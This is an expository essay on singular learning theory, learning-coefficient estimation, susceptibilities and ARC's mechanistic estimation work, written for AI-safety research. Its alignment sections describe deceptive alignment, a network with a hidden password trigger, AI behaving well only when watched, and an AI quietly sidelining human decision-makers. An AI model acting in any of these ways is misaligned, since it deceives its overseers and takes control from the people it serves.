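The rule also corrects a prominent criticism. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers 128 tanh units without biases that learn the zero function from a single input. It puts λ at 64, on the grounds that setting all 128 input weights to zero is enough. The post argues that this value would be observable only with an astronomical amount of data, because a network's finer variations affect its loss too little to detect with ordinary datasets. But the rule counts how many terms of 1 + 3 + 5 + … fit within 128. The first eleven add up to 121, and the remaining 7 covers 7/23 of the twelfth, for a total of about 11.3. λ is at most half of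 that, or about 5.65.

The post overlooked how little the output changes when all the input weights are small. If they are of size s, the 128 output weights can easily be chosen to cancel the first eleven terms of the expansion, leaving a remainder of order s²³. The squared error is then of order s⁴⁶, so acceptable input weights shrink only as n^(−1/46). Halving them would take 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, times as much data. The value of 64 was wrong, but the post's concern about the limit was justified, because no dataset will ever be large enough to bring this 256-parameter network close to it.

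## What measurements of the learning coefficient show

Mathematicians have exact values of λ for only a few families of small networks. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss.

### From an average loss to an exponent

Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within t of the minimum is roughly proportional to tᵞ, where the exponent γ is the learning coefficient λ. If each setting is weighted by exp(−τt), where t is its excess loss, the average excess loss is λ/τ, so multiplying that average by τ gives λ. For example, with τ = 1,000 and a loss of w², the sampled values of w are typically about 0.022 and the average loss is 0.0005, which gives λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the average loss is 0.00025, which gives λ = 1/4.

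In physics, the quadratic case is the equipartition theorem. At temperature T, each quadratic term in a system's energy contributes kT/2 on average. Warming a system with average energy λkT by one degree takes λk of energy, which is its heat capacity, so the learning coefficient λ is a kind of heat capacity.

Edmund Lau and colleagues turned this relation into a practical estimator, which Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give as

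λ̂ = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)].

Here w* is the trained parameters, Lₙ is the average loss on n examples, and β is the inverse temperature, so nβ plays the part of τ. The average runs over settings w drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (g/2)·|w − w*|²).

The last term, with strength g, pulls the samples back towards w*, so they describe one solution rather than the whole parameter space. Researchers draw the samples by Langevin sampling, using a small random batch of data at each step to save computation.

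### Settings that change the answer

Watanabe's theory suggests β = 1/ln n, so nβ is about 1,086 for 10,000 examples. The theory doesn't specify g, which can affect the estimate just as much. If the loss rises as ½μw² along some direction, where μ is the curvature, that direction adds ½·nβμ/(nβμ + g) to the estimate. The table shows this contribution for nβ = 1,000.

| Curvature μ | Contribution if g = 100 | Contribution if g = 1 |
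|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

A strong pull hides the shallow directions, while a weak one reveals them but lets the samples drift to a different solution. The estimate also depends on the step size and the length of the run, and it can be negative if the sampler finds settings with a lower loss than the trained ones.

### Stages of learning

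Zhongtian Chen and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on the toy model of superposition. Their network had six features, two hidden dimensions and 18 parameters, and only one feature was active at a time. Its solutions place features at the corners of a polygon. The network was small enough that they could sample its posterior as well as train it. Under both procedures, it tended to move from solutions with a high loss and a low λ to solutions with a lower loss and a higher λ. The free-energy formula suggests this order, but matching the order is weaker evidence than matching numerical values.

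In mid-2023, Murfet used the same formula to make a less obvious prediction, that training should include stages in which the loss stays roughly flat while λ falls. If two solutions have the same loss but their λ differs by 10, their free energies at 10,000 examples differ by 10·ln(10,000), or about 92. The posterior then favours the solution with the lower λ by a factor of about 10⁴⁰.

Jesse Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues then tracked λ̂ through the training of small transformers. Murfet reports one stage of this kind in their language models and two in transformers that learned linear regression, which means fitting a linear rule to examples in the input. Someone who watched only the loss would probably have missed these stages, which Murfet compares to the pruning of connections in a developing brain.

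A simpler measurement might have detected them. Murfet notes that the total curvature of the loss could reflect such a change, but apparently didn't in one of the regression stages. Suppose four directions each have curvature 1, and later one has curvature 4 while the other three are flat. The total is 4 both times, but λ falls from 2 to 1/2. An estimate of λ can therefore detect a change that the total misses, although counting the curved directions would detect it too.

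Murfet also describes work on transformers trained on linear regression that shows a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The transformers first used ridge regression, a simple, general method that makes larger errors. Later they moved to a more complex and more accurate method that suited their particular training data.

### Susceptibilities

We can't tell from the value of λ̂ for a whole network which part has changed, or which data caused the change. Researchers at Timaeus address this with susceptibilities, a concept from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how a material's magnetisation responds to a small external field. In a network, the "field" is a small change in the data.

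Choose one component of the network, such as an attention head, and let φ be the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary. Then mix a share h of some other kind of data into the training distribution. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, evaluated at h = 0,

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the posterior. It also equals minus the covariance of φ and ΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Researchers can therefore estimate the response from samples around the existing network, without retraining it.

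For example, let a component have a single weight, with a loss of ½w² on ordinary data and 1.5w² on the new data. Mixing in a share h makes the loss ½(1 + 2h)w², so the average of φ becomes 1/(2nβ(1 + 2h)). This average falls as h grows because the new data constrain the weight more tightly, so the susceptibility is negative. The susceptibility is reliable only for small changes in the data. At h = 0.1 the average falls by 17 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent predicted by the slope at h = 0. At h = 0.5 it falls by half, while the slope predicts a fall to zero.

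Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measured susceptibilities in a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. Earlier work had found an induction circuit of five heads in this model by switching off one head at a time. An induction circuit continues repeated patterns. If a text has contained "Prior Art" and "Prior" comes up again, the circuit raises the probability of "Art".

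Baker and colleagues took 20,000 word fragments from each of several datasets and calculated every head's susceptibility to each one. They then looked for the patterns of joint variation that accounted for most of the differences. The largest pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. All the heads shared it, and it concerned where words begin and end. The next pattern separated the five induction heads from the other eleven. If the sign of each head's value were a coin flip, the chance of matching the known division in both layers would be about 1 in 16,000. The separation appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starting points.

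As a control, Baker and colleagues checked whether susceptibilities merely repeat simpler measurements. They found very small correlations with the loss on each word fragment and with the change in loss after removing a head. But the pattern that separates the induction heads accounts for only 1.8 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second, and a third pattern corresponded less clearly to the heads that close brackets. They name the sampling as their main limitation, because they don't understand well how its settings affect the results.

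Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They measured responses to 780,000 word fragments in context and found 510 clusters of similar responses, such as those to words that start a sentence or to the exponent 2 in algebra. Half the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a somewhat larger Pythia model. This match is encouraging, though sparse autoencoders are not an independent standard of truth. The clusters also persisted in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

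### Choosing data to shape structure

A matrix of susceptibilities gives the change in structure that follows from a small change in the data. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet inverted this matrix to find the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in structure. Suppose one component has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two kinds of data. The smallest adjustment that should change the component by 1 unit adds 0.12 of the first kind and 0.16 of the second, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

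Wang and Murfet tried this on the 3-million-parameter model. They used the susceptibilities to identify the word fragments most closely connected with the induction circuit, then multiplied the weight of those fragments in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier than usual, and models trained at 4 often had three of them, compared with one or sometimes two in ordinary models. The result is interesting because the measurements led to the right fragments. Any network would be expected to have trouble learning repeated patterns without practice on them.

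In a second, more direct test of the theory, small transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out badly nested strings with equal numbers of each parenthesis, such as "))((", so two rules fitted every example: accept strings with equal counts, or accept only properly nested strings. If two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise λ more for one rule than for the other, and then added more of them.

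They measured success on the strings that the training data had left out. A model scores close to 1 on these if it learned nesting and close to 0 if it learned to count. They trained 100 models on each dataset:

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ̂ | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | raise λ for nesting | higher for nesting, unchanged for counting | 0.004 |
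| Extra "almost equal" strings | raise λ for counting | lower for both, much more so for nesting | 0.497 |

The almost nested strings worked as intended, and all 100 models learned to count. The almost equal strings moved the models in the intended direction, but for a different reason than Wang and Murfet had predicted. They suggest that the changes in the data may have been too large for a method that assumes tiny ones, as in the single-weight example.

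In both cases, the change in λ̂ correctly indicated which rule would become more common, and Wang and Murfet used only examples that both rules classify identically. This is the strongest evidence so far that λ̂ matters for what training produces. It still relies on the unproven assumption that ordinary training favours the same solutions as the posterior, although the experiment supports that assumption in this one task.

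### A billion parameters

Researchers have since estimated λ in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they had no known mechanism to compare the estimates with. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, supplied one for Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Its developers published 154 checkpoints, or copies saved during training. The task was to predict the closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )", and the model's final accuracy was only about 60 per cent.

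Ji and colleagues first identified the circuit without using λ. They switched off each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 blocks of neurons called MLPs), traced which depended on which, and arrived at a circuit of 26. Removing the information that these components used to track open brackets cut accuracy on new strings from 61 to 15 per cent. Removing random information of the same size left it between 58 and 63 per cent.

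They next found that sampling under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained network. Pulling the samples back toward the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this made the estimate depend only on the pull. Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples inside a fixed region where the predictions stay nearly the same.

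Within this region, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At one typical setting, only about 0.03 per cent of the estimate came from anything beyond curvature. The estimate also kept growing as nβ increased, and a hundredfold increase made it about 16 times as large.

The estimate keeps growing because the model has no clear boundary between steep and flat directions. Suppose the curvature of the i-th steepest direction is i^(−5/3). Then about 63 directions have curvature above 1/1,000, and about 1,000 have curvature above 1/100,000. If instead 63 directions had curvature 1 and all the others were exactly flat, both counts would be 63. As precision increases, the estimate approaches a fixed λ at a practical setting only if there is such a gap between steep and flat directions.

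Ji and colleagues also compared each component's estimated λ with its importance, which they measured by switching the component off. In the final model, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. On ordinary text containing brackets, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Between checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But replacing the component's own history of importance with the median history of all the components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend across the whole model.

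The estimate that counts constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own importance and 0.13 with the median history. Among the 26 circuit components, however, the correlation with importance was only 0.09. According to Ji and colleagues, a circuit component grows more important mainly by becoming steeper along directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't add to the count. Someone monitoring λ̂ to detect a known circuit strengthening would have missed most of the change. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so other circuits may behave differently.

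### Vaintrob's objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob praises Timaeus's experiments but disputes what they confirm. He calls the measurements "strictly thermodynamic". Free energy, susceptibility and heat capacity exist for any system with a Gibbs distribution, whether or not its loss has singular points. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, had already treated sample size as an inverse temperature and defined a "learning capacity" that corresponds to heat capacity. A useful measurement of λ̂ is therefore not evidence that Watanabe's theorems describe the network.

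The theorems apply exactly when the singularity is exact and the data are unlimited. Vaintrob points out that a tiny change to the loss will nearly always destroy a singularity, apart from the ones that the architecture itself guarantees. The loss w⁴ + 0.01w² is like the similar example in the previous section, with a limit of λ = 1/2 but an effective value near 1/4 at distances above 0.1. The estimator, with no pull towards the solution, gives:

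| nβ | Estimate λ̂ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

With β = 1, a researcher with far fewer than 10,000 examples would measure a value near 1/4. That value would correctly describe the posterior at that scale, although the theorem's value would still hold in the limit of large n. With β = 1/ln n, 10,000 examples still give only about 0.30.

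On this view, the true limit for a real network would be close to half the number of parameters, as in a regular model, apart from corrections for built-in symmetries. The small measured values would have little to do with this limit. Exact singularities do occur when a network has units that the target doesn't need, as in Kurumadani's bound, but ordinary text isn't generated by a smaller copy of the network that learns it.

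Vaintrob's most detailed example concerns low-rank matrices. Two matrices, A and B, are trained so that their product equals a target matrix M. The free energy depends only on the singular values of M, which measure how strongly M stretches its inputs along different directions. If some singular values are zero, the problem is singular, and the theorem gives the free energy once there are enough examples to distinguish the smallest nonzero singular value from zero. The number of examples needed grows as one over the square of that value.

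In trained networks, the singular values of the weight matrices fall off gradually. Vaintrob describes most of them as roughly i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 500th value is about 0.083 and the 501st is less than 0.1 per cent smaller. To apply the theorem, we would have to choose a cutoff and treat the values below it as zero and those above it as clearly nonzero. If the cutoff falls after the 500th value, the number of examples must be much larger than about 144 for the 500th value to be detectable, and much smaller than about 144 for the 501st to be negligible. No number satisfies both conditions, and the same problem arises at any other cutoff in the gradual part.

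Vaintrob reports that for such matrices the theorem does not predict even roughly how the free energy grows. He leaves out much of the mathematics and concedes that learning a matrix product may be a poor model of learning in general. The measurements in Pythia-1B support his premise, since the curvatures there also fall off without a gap.

He also cites the mean-field calculation for modular addition. The leading coefficient of its free energy is a numerical integral that need not be rational, whereas λ always is. The experimental support for that calculation is weaker than he suggests, as the section on statistical mechanics explained.

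### What defenders can answer

Before Vaintrob's post, Murfet described the experiments as a way to validate that researchers can estimate λ at scale and that the estimate reflects real things about networks. This is why Timaeus studied cases in which it could confirm the stages of learning independently. Vaintrob accepts that the experiments validate the estimates. But Murfet also wrote that the work's value lies largely in validating "the fundamental claims made by SLT", and that experiments which confirm a theory support many more conclusions than isolated findings do. Vaintrob denies that the experiments validate SLT's fundamental claims.

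A good general argument for Murfet's side is that scientists often use formulas for large n when n is small. Stirling's formula for n! is exact only in the limit, yet at n = 1 it gives 0.92, which is 8 per cent too low. The fact that the free-energy formula describes a limit does not by itself rule out a similar success.

Stirling's formula, however, has a known error of about one part in 12n, whereas the size of the free-energy formula's remainder is unknown and can increase with the number of parameters. Suppose two solutions have the same loss, and the λ term favours one by 92 at 10,000 examples. In a network with 3 million parameters, a difference in the remainder of 0.0001 per parameter would add up to 300 and could reverse the preference. The dispute is therefore about whether nL and λ·ln n are the largest terms at the amount of data where networks learn to generalise. The bracket experiment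 suggests that λ̂ predicts the preference at least sometimes.

### An exact theory used as an effective one

The measurements can be useful without the limit. For a fixed loss function with minimum L*, the free energy F, treated as a function of nβ, satisfies

dF/d(nβ) = average loss = L* + λ̂/(nβ).

This identity holds for any Gibbs distribution if the estimate has no extra pull towards the solution. If λ̂ is constant, adding up the last term gives λ·ln(nβ), which is Watanabe's formula without its smaller terms. If λ̂ varies, we can still add up the measured values. For w⁴ + 0.01w², the free energy rises by 1.40 between nβ = 100 and nβ = 10,000. A constant λ̂ at the limiting value of 1/2 would give 2.30, and a constant 1/4 would give 1.15.

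Hydrogen gas behaves in a similar way. Its heat capacity per molecule is about 3k/2 at 50 kelvin, because the molecules only move from place to place. At room temperature it is about 5k/2, because they also rotate, and at several thousand kelvin it approaches 7k/2 as they begin to vibrate. Engineers can safely use 5k/2 at room temperature, although it isn't the value in either limit, because rotation and vibration set in at very different temperatures and the heat capacity hardly changes over the wide range between them. In networks, by contrast, λ̂ rises as the temperature falls and finer directions begin to matter.

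Singular learning theory works as an effective theory in the experiments described here. Its theorems define a quantity exactly in a limit, and researchers use that quantity to describe networks far from the limit. This is legitimate, as it is for hydrogen, but an effective theory needs a regime of validity. Researchers would have to show that λ̂ stays nearly constant over some range of nβ and g, or report how it varies. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found no such range for individual components on the bracket task. Without such a range, comparisons at fixed settings, like those in the bracket experiment with small transformers, can still be informative, but the value of λ̂ depends on the settings as much as on the network.

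## Which style gives alignment what it needs

Someone deciding whether to release an AI system cares less about the value of λ̂ than about what the system will do. If two networks score the same on every test their developers can think of, the developers still need to know whether the networks will behave alike elsewhere and, if not, which is safe to use.

More testing rules out rare failures only slowly. A network that fails on three inputs in a million still has about a one in 20 chance of passing a million random tests. Hoogland adds that two models that behave identically on all the training data can still behave differently in deployment. His example is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a goal other than the intended one behaves well during training and acts on that goal later.

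### The same score, different networks

One case of the toy model of superposition can be worked out exactly. A network must store two features, A and B, in one number, and each feature is active with probability 0.3. A "dropping" network stores A perfectly and always outputs B's average value, 0.15, for B. An "averaging" network outputs the mean of A and B for both. Both networks have a loss of 0.0775. If the inputs change so that B never occurs, the dropping network's loss falls to 0.0225, while the averaging network's falls only to 0.05. If A and B instead always take the same value, the averaging network makes no errors, while the dropping network's loss stays at 0.0775.

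Developers can therefore answer their question completely for the toy model. For a language model, they can conclude only that equal loss can hide such a difference, because nobody has a list of the model's features or knows how often they occur together.

An exact definition could cover every input. For example, two networks are equivalent if they always give the same output. No test set can establish this for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 fragments, so someone would have to prove equivalence from the weights. Equivalence is also the wrong target, since the developers want both networks to avoid harm and don't mind if they word a recipe differently. Harm has no True Name yet, and no one has a way to check for it in a large network.

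An effective theory would predict how each network's average error changes with the data, and how large the error in that prediction is. It can distinguish the networks only if it keeps the variable in which they differ, so a theory that described the two toy networks by their loss alone would give both the same description. Even a good effective theory describes typical inputs and can fail on rare ones, just as a Gaussian curve approximates the number of heads in 100 coin flips well near the average but poorly when every flip lands the same way.

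The measured learning coefficient can differ between networks with equal loss, and in the experiment with nested brackets it indicated which rule training would favour. But it doesn't show on which inputs two networks disagree, or whether they disagree at all. In Skalse's polynomial model, the functions 0 and x⁴ have the same λ. In the linear network with two 2 × 2 matrices, solutions with λ = 2 and λ = 3/2 compute the same function.

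### Rare cases and opponents

People who want exact definitions argue that safety depends on the cases where averages are misleading. For example, a network could behave well unless its input contains one particular 128-bit password. Its average behavior over inputs would be almost the same as a harmless network's. Random testing would need about 10³⁸ tries to find the password, but an attacker who knows it needs only one. A worst-case guarantee rules out such a network, while a typical-case guarantee permits it because it covers only nearly all inputs.

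Physicists can usually rely on samples because nature isn't optimised to mislead them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that trained networks are different because gradient descent has heavily optimised their parameters to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them. It concludes that researchers can learn about the world's data from samples but should study the network itself by analysing its internal structure.

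The same essay gives a reason to doubt that worst-case guarantees can cover every network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone could hide a password in a network's weights this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC's response is to watch training and record structure as it forms. Researchers would then have to restrict their theorems to networks whose training they could inspect, so exact theories need a regime of validity too.

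### Steam engines again

The case for physics-style models is that people can't define the right variables before finding them. Hoogland makes this case with the explosion of a steamboat's boiler at Norwich in 1817, which killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Hoogland says the committee also asked for research into the gas laws, and that thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases followed within 20 to 50 years. He compares the valves to guardrails on AI models and the pressure tests to tests for dangerous abilities.

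The explosion and the practical recommendations are well documented, but the link from boiler safety to thermodynamics is weak. In the 1824 essay that founded thermodynamics, Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine could get from heat and whether another substance would serve better than steam. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, developed his ideas around 1850 and were also mainly concerned with work and the nature of heat. Engineers can calculate the stress around the wall of a cylindrical boiler without any theory of heat, by multiplying the pressure by the radius and dividing by the thickness. Much of the improvement in boiler safety came from better materials, inspection, insurance and legal codes. In 1905, long after thermodynamics was mature, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and led to stricter rules.

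Measurement helped safety sooner. In the 1820s the French government asked the Academy of Sciences for data on high-pressure steam, and Pierre Dulong and François Arago measured its temperature at pressures up to about 24 atmospheres. Water boils at about 180 °C under ten atmospheres, so a metal plug that melts slightly above that temperature will release the steam before the pressure rises much further. An engineer can choose the plug from a table of measurements without any deeper theory.

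Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that thermodynamics became necessary for safety, which is more than this history supports. Their other example, nuclear power, is better. Before building the pile that reached a chain reaction in 1942, Enrico Fermi's group measured how close its experimental piles were to one and calculated the size it needed. Theory came first there because tinkering was too dangerous. Simon and colleagues use steam engines and aeroplanes to make the more modest claim that technology often comes before the science that explains it.

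The steam engine does support the point about variables. Carnot wrongly thought of heat as a fluid that passes through an engine without being used up, yet he correctly concluded that no engine working between two temperatures can be more efficient than a reversible one. Clausius didn't name entropy until 1865, so anyone who had insisted on exact definitions in 1817 would probably have defined the fluid instead. But the finished theory also meets the demand for theorems. An engine with its boiler at 180 °C and its condenser at 40 °C can turn at most 31 per cent of its heat into work, and this limit holds for every design, including untried ones.

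### The argument of *You Are What You Eat*

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues attribute differences between equally accurate networks to the algorithms the networks have learned, such as counting and nesting in the bracket experiment. Their claim that people can describe these algorithms is less certain, since they expect the algorithms to look more like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb than tidy code.

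They argue that structure in the data produces the structure in the network. When asked why data matter more than architecture or computing power, Hoogland replied that one architecture trained on different data gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. The experiments that changed the training data to encourage induction heads directly support the claim, though only in small models.

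If the claim is right, it covers most current alignment methods, which Hoogland describes as ordinary training methods with different data. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards a model for good outputs. It can train a model to do mathematics, with a program checking the answers, or to produce what people like, with human preferences setting the reward.

The paper's most distinctive premise is that training could settle on a simpler, less accurate solution even when the data uniquely specify the intended behaviour. In the free-energy formula, the posterior gives more weight to the simpler solution as long as n/ln n is smaller than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. For the 300 billion word fragments in GPT-3's training data, n/ln n is about 11 billion. If the intended behaviour's λ is higher by one million, the simpler solution gets more weight when its loss is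 higher by less than about 0.00009. A solution that goes wrong on one fragment in a million, adding 10 units of loss each time, has an average loss only 0.00001 higher, so it gets more weight than the intended behaviour. One that goes wrong on one fragment in 10,000 has an average loss 0.001 higher, so it gets less.

The gap of one million is invented, and the calculation ignores the formula's remainder and the difference between training and Bayesian learning. The calculation still shows that this bias, if it operates in large models, protects rare misbehaviour best. The direct evidence comes from the small transformers trained on linear regression. They eventually reached the more accurate solution, so they are better evidence for the order of learning than for training getting stuck.

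The paper then argues that the intended behaviour is probably not the simple one. Human values involve exceptions and subtle distinctions, so shortcuts can satisfy a long specification most of the time. Training data also contain patterns that developers don't want a system to act on, such as the fact that gaining resources helps with almost any goal. Murfet's "Queen's dilemma" describes an AI system that learns how poor human decisions are compared with its own, and sidelines people without openly contradicting them. The premise that the intended behaviour is not the simple one has the least evidence. A model trained on human writing must represent a great deal about human values to predict the text, so the extra complexity of acting on them might be small. However, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which a little further training easily undid safety training, which suggests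 that safety training changes models only shallowly.

From these premises, the paper concludes that alignment requires an understanding of how data shape structure and how structure determines generalisation. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that developers who rely on data alone take a risk they can't measure. Monitoring a system in use, or restricting what it can do, might also reduce that risk. The paper concedes that it is quite plausible that the necessary understanding is out of reach. It cites as encouragement the interpretable features that sparse autoencoders found, and Arthur Eddington's 1926 remark that people could study the inside of a star by connecting theory with what they observe outside. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* is less encouraging about the features. It reports that by 2024 and 2025,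 methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones, and teams that mapped the same model got different results.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that the paper acknowledges but doesn't solve. The formula above assumes independent examples from a fixed source, but an agent's actions affect the data its network learns from.

### Elegant theory and empty theory

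Even people who agree that alignment needs theory have to decide which theory to support. In *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, Vaintrob describes two ways theory goes wrong. Some projects near academic fields he knows are at best an excuse to get AI funding for a favourite topic, and at worst strings of fashionable terms with no content, which funders support because they can't tell the difference. Useful theorists are prone to what he calls an elegance trap. They start well, but keep making one big programme deeper or more general long after it has stopped producing ideas that anyone else can use.

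Vaintrob gives counter-examples to his own warning. Georg Cantor, Paul Dirac, Dan Shechtman and Andrew Wiles all followed directions they found elegant, while the people around them took a long time to understand or apply the results. Vaintrob thinks those breakthroughs could have come sooner if the scientists had tested and explained their ideas better. He also complains that people who fear ungrounded research dismiss even mild improvements to known methods as too theoretical.

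Vaintrob's warning applies to both styles. Singular learning theory could become an elegance trap if researchers credited its theorems with every useful measurement, and agent foundations could become one if researchers never applied its definitions to a real system. Vaintrob offers no rule for recognising when to stop, and says it is hard even in hindsight to work out which ideas proved useful. A research programme is easier to judge if it tries to outperform an existing method on a task that outsiders can score, and ARC has adopted a goal of this kind.

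### Estimates that compete with sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple alignment scheme in which developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They then search for the distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes most frequent, and train the model to make them rare on that distribution. The search adds the adversary that average-case theories leave out. But the scheme requires an estimate of how often catastrophes happen, and random sampling produces one very slowly when they are rare. AIcrowd, which hosts a contest for ARC, also says a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for obvious traps.

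Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the computation needed for the estimate. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one, while estimating the conditions separately takes roughly three million. But the second method depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

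ARC's "matching sampling principle" makes the goal more precise. Every network architecture should have an estimator, and every setting of the weights should have an explanation no longer than roughly the weights. Given the weights and the explanation, the estimator should be as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. To stop the explanation from containing the answer, ARC adds a context to the input and requires accuracy on average over random contexts. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many for the explanation to list an answer for each.

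The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC doesn't define this formally, but the idea is that the estimator must not assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs and a rough calculation from its weights gives an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100 divided by the 1,048,576 possible inputs, or about 0.0001, unless it had an explanation of why the output is always 1. The sampler's assumption is risky because a system that behaves well whenever people are watching can exploit it.

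The explanation might be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. ARC wants an algorithm to use it, which distinguishes this work from most interpretability research. Still, in a talk on *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC presented the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, one tied to practical value.

### How the calculation works

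ARC's clearest result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs without running it. Roberts and his co-authors mostly studied fixed inputs and averaged over random networks, so their results don't describe any particular network.

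The method carries an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer. Suppose two neurons receive independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and each applies ReLU. Their outputs have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A third neuron subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682, and if it were exactly Gaussian, the third neuron's average output would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so the Gaussian estimate is 17 per cent too high. If the third neuron instead adds 50 such outputs and subtracts 50 others, the error falls to about 0.1 per cent. Sampling would need about two million runs to be as accurate.

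The algorithm reduces the error further by also tracking cumulants, which include the mean and the variance. Cumulants beyond second order measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The excess kurtosis in the coin-flip example is a normalized fourth-order cumulant. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error falls as 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width.

Theory also improved the design. The covariance of two different neurons is small in a wide network, so a short series describes it well. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink, so the same series fails. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately and add a related correction. When they removed both changes, the error stopped falling with width, as their analysis predicted.

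They prove that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently small errors, the best version reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. Their experiments used ReLU, with networks 256 neurons wide:

| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
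| 8 | worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Rare outputs matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that rarely triggers and estimated how often it would. Using the same compute as 5,695 sample runs, their method had a relative error under 30 per cent for probabilities near two in a million. Sampling would need over six million runs to match that. The method beat every alternative they tried until the probability was almost 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

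### Where the estimates stop working

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. The ratio of depth to width also controls the infinite-width approximation. With K = 3, going from 4 to 32 layers at the same width would make the squared error about 500 times as large. ARC and AIcrowd chose a hard case of this kind for the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which uses networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep.

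*A technique census of Phase 1* (August 2026), an entrant's survey of the contest, lists methods that propagate moments or cumulants as "closed as a competitor", which is a participant's judgement. In the consolidated *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026) reported on 18 August that the phase had closed. Results on held-out networks were apparently still to come.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* lists other limits. The algorithm often takes longer than sampling in wall-clock time because nobody has optimised it for the hardware, and its guarantees apply only to random weights. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter more than the low-order ones the method tracks. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to successfully train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

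For trained networks, ARC hopes to update an explanation at each training step. One idea is to describe the weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that a method for typical networks applies again. *A Mike's-Eye View* uses the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed form a short, complete description of AlphaZero, but using it means repeating the training. A useful explanation would have to be longer and faster to use.

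ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. But the essay says that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires finding and using structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

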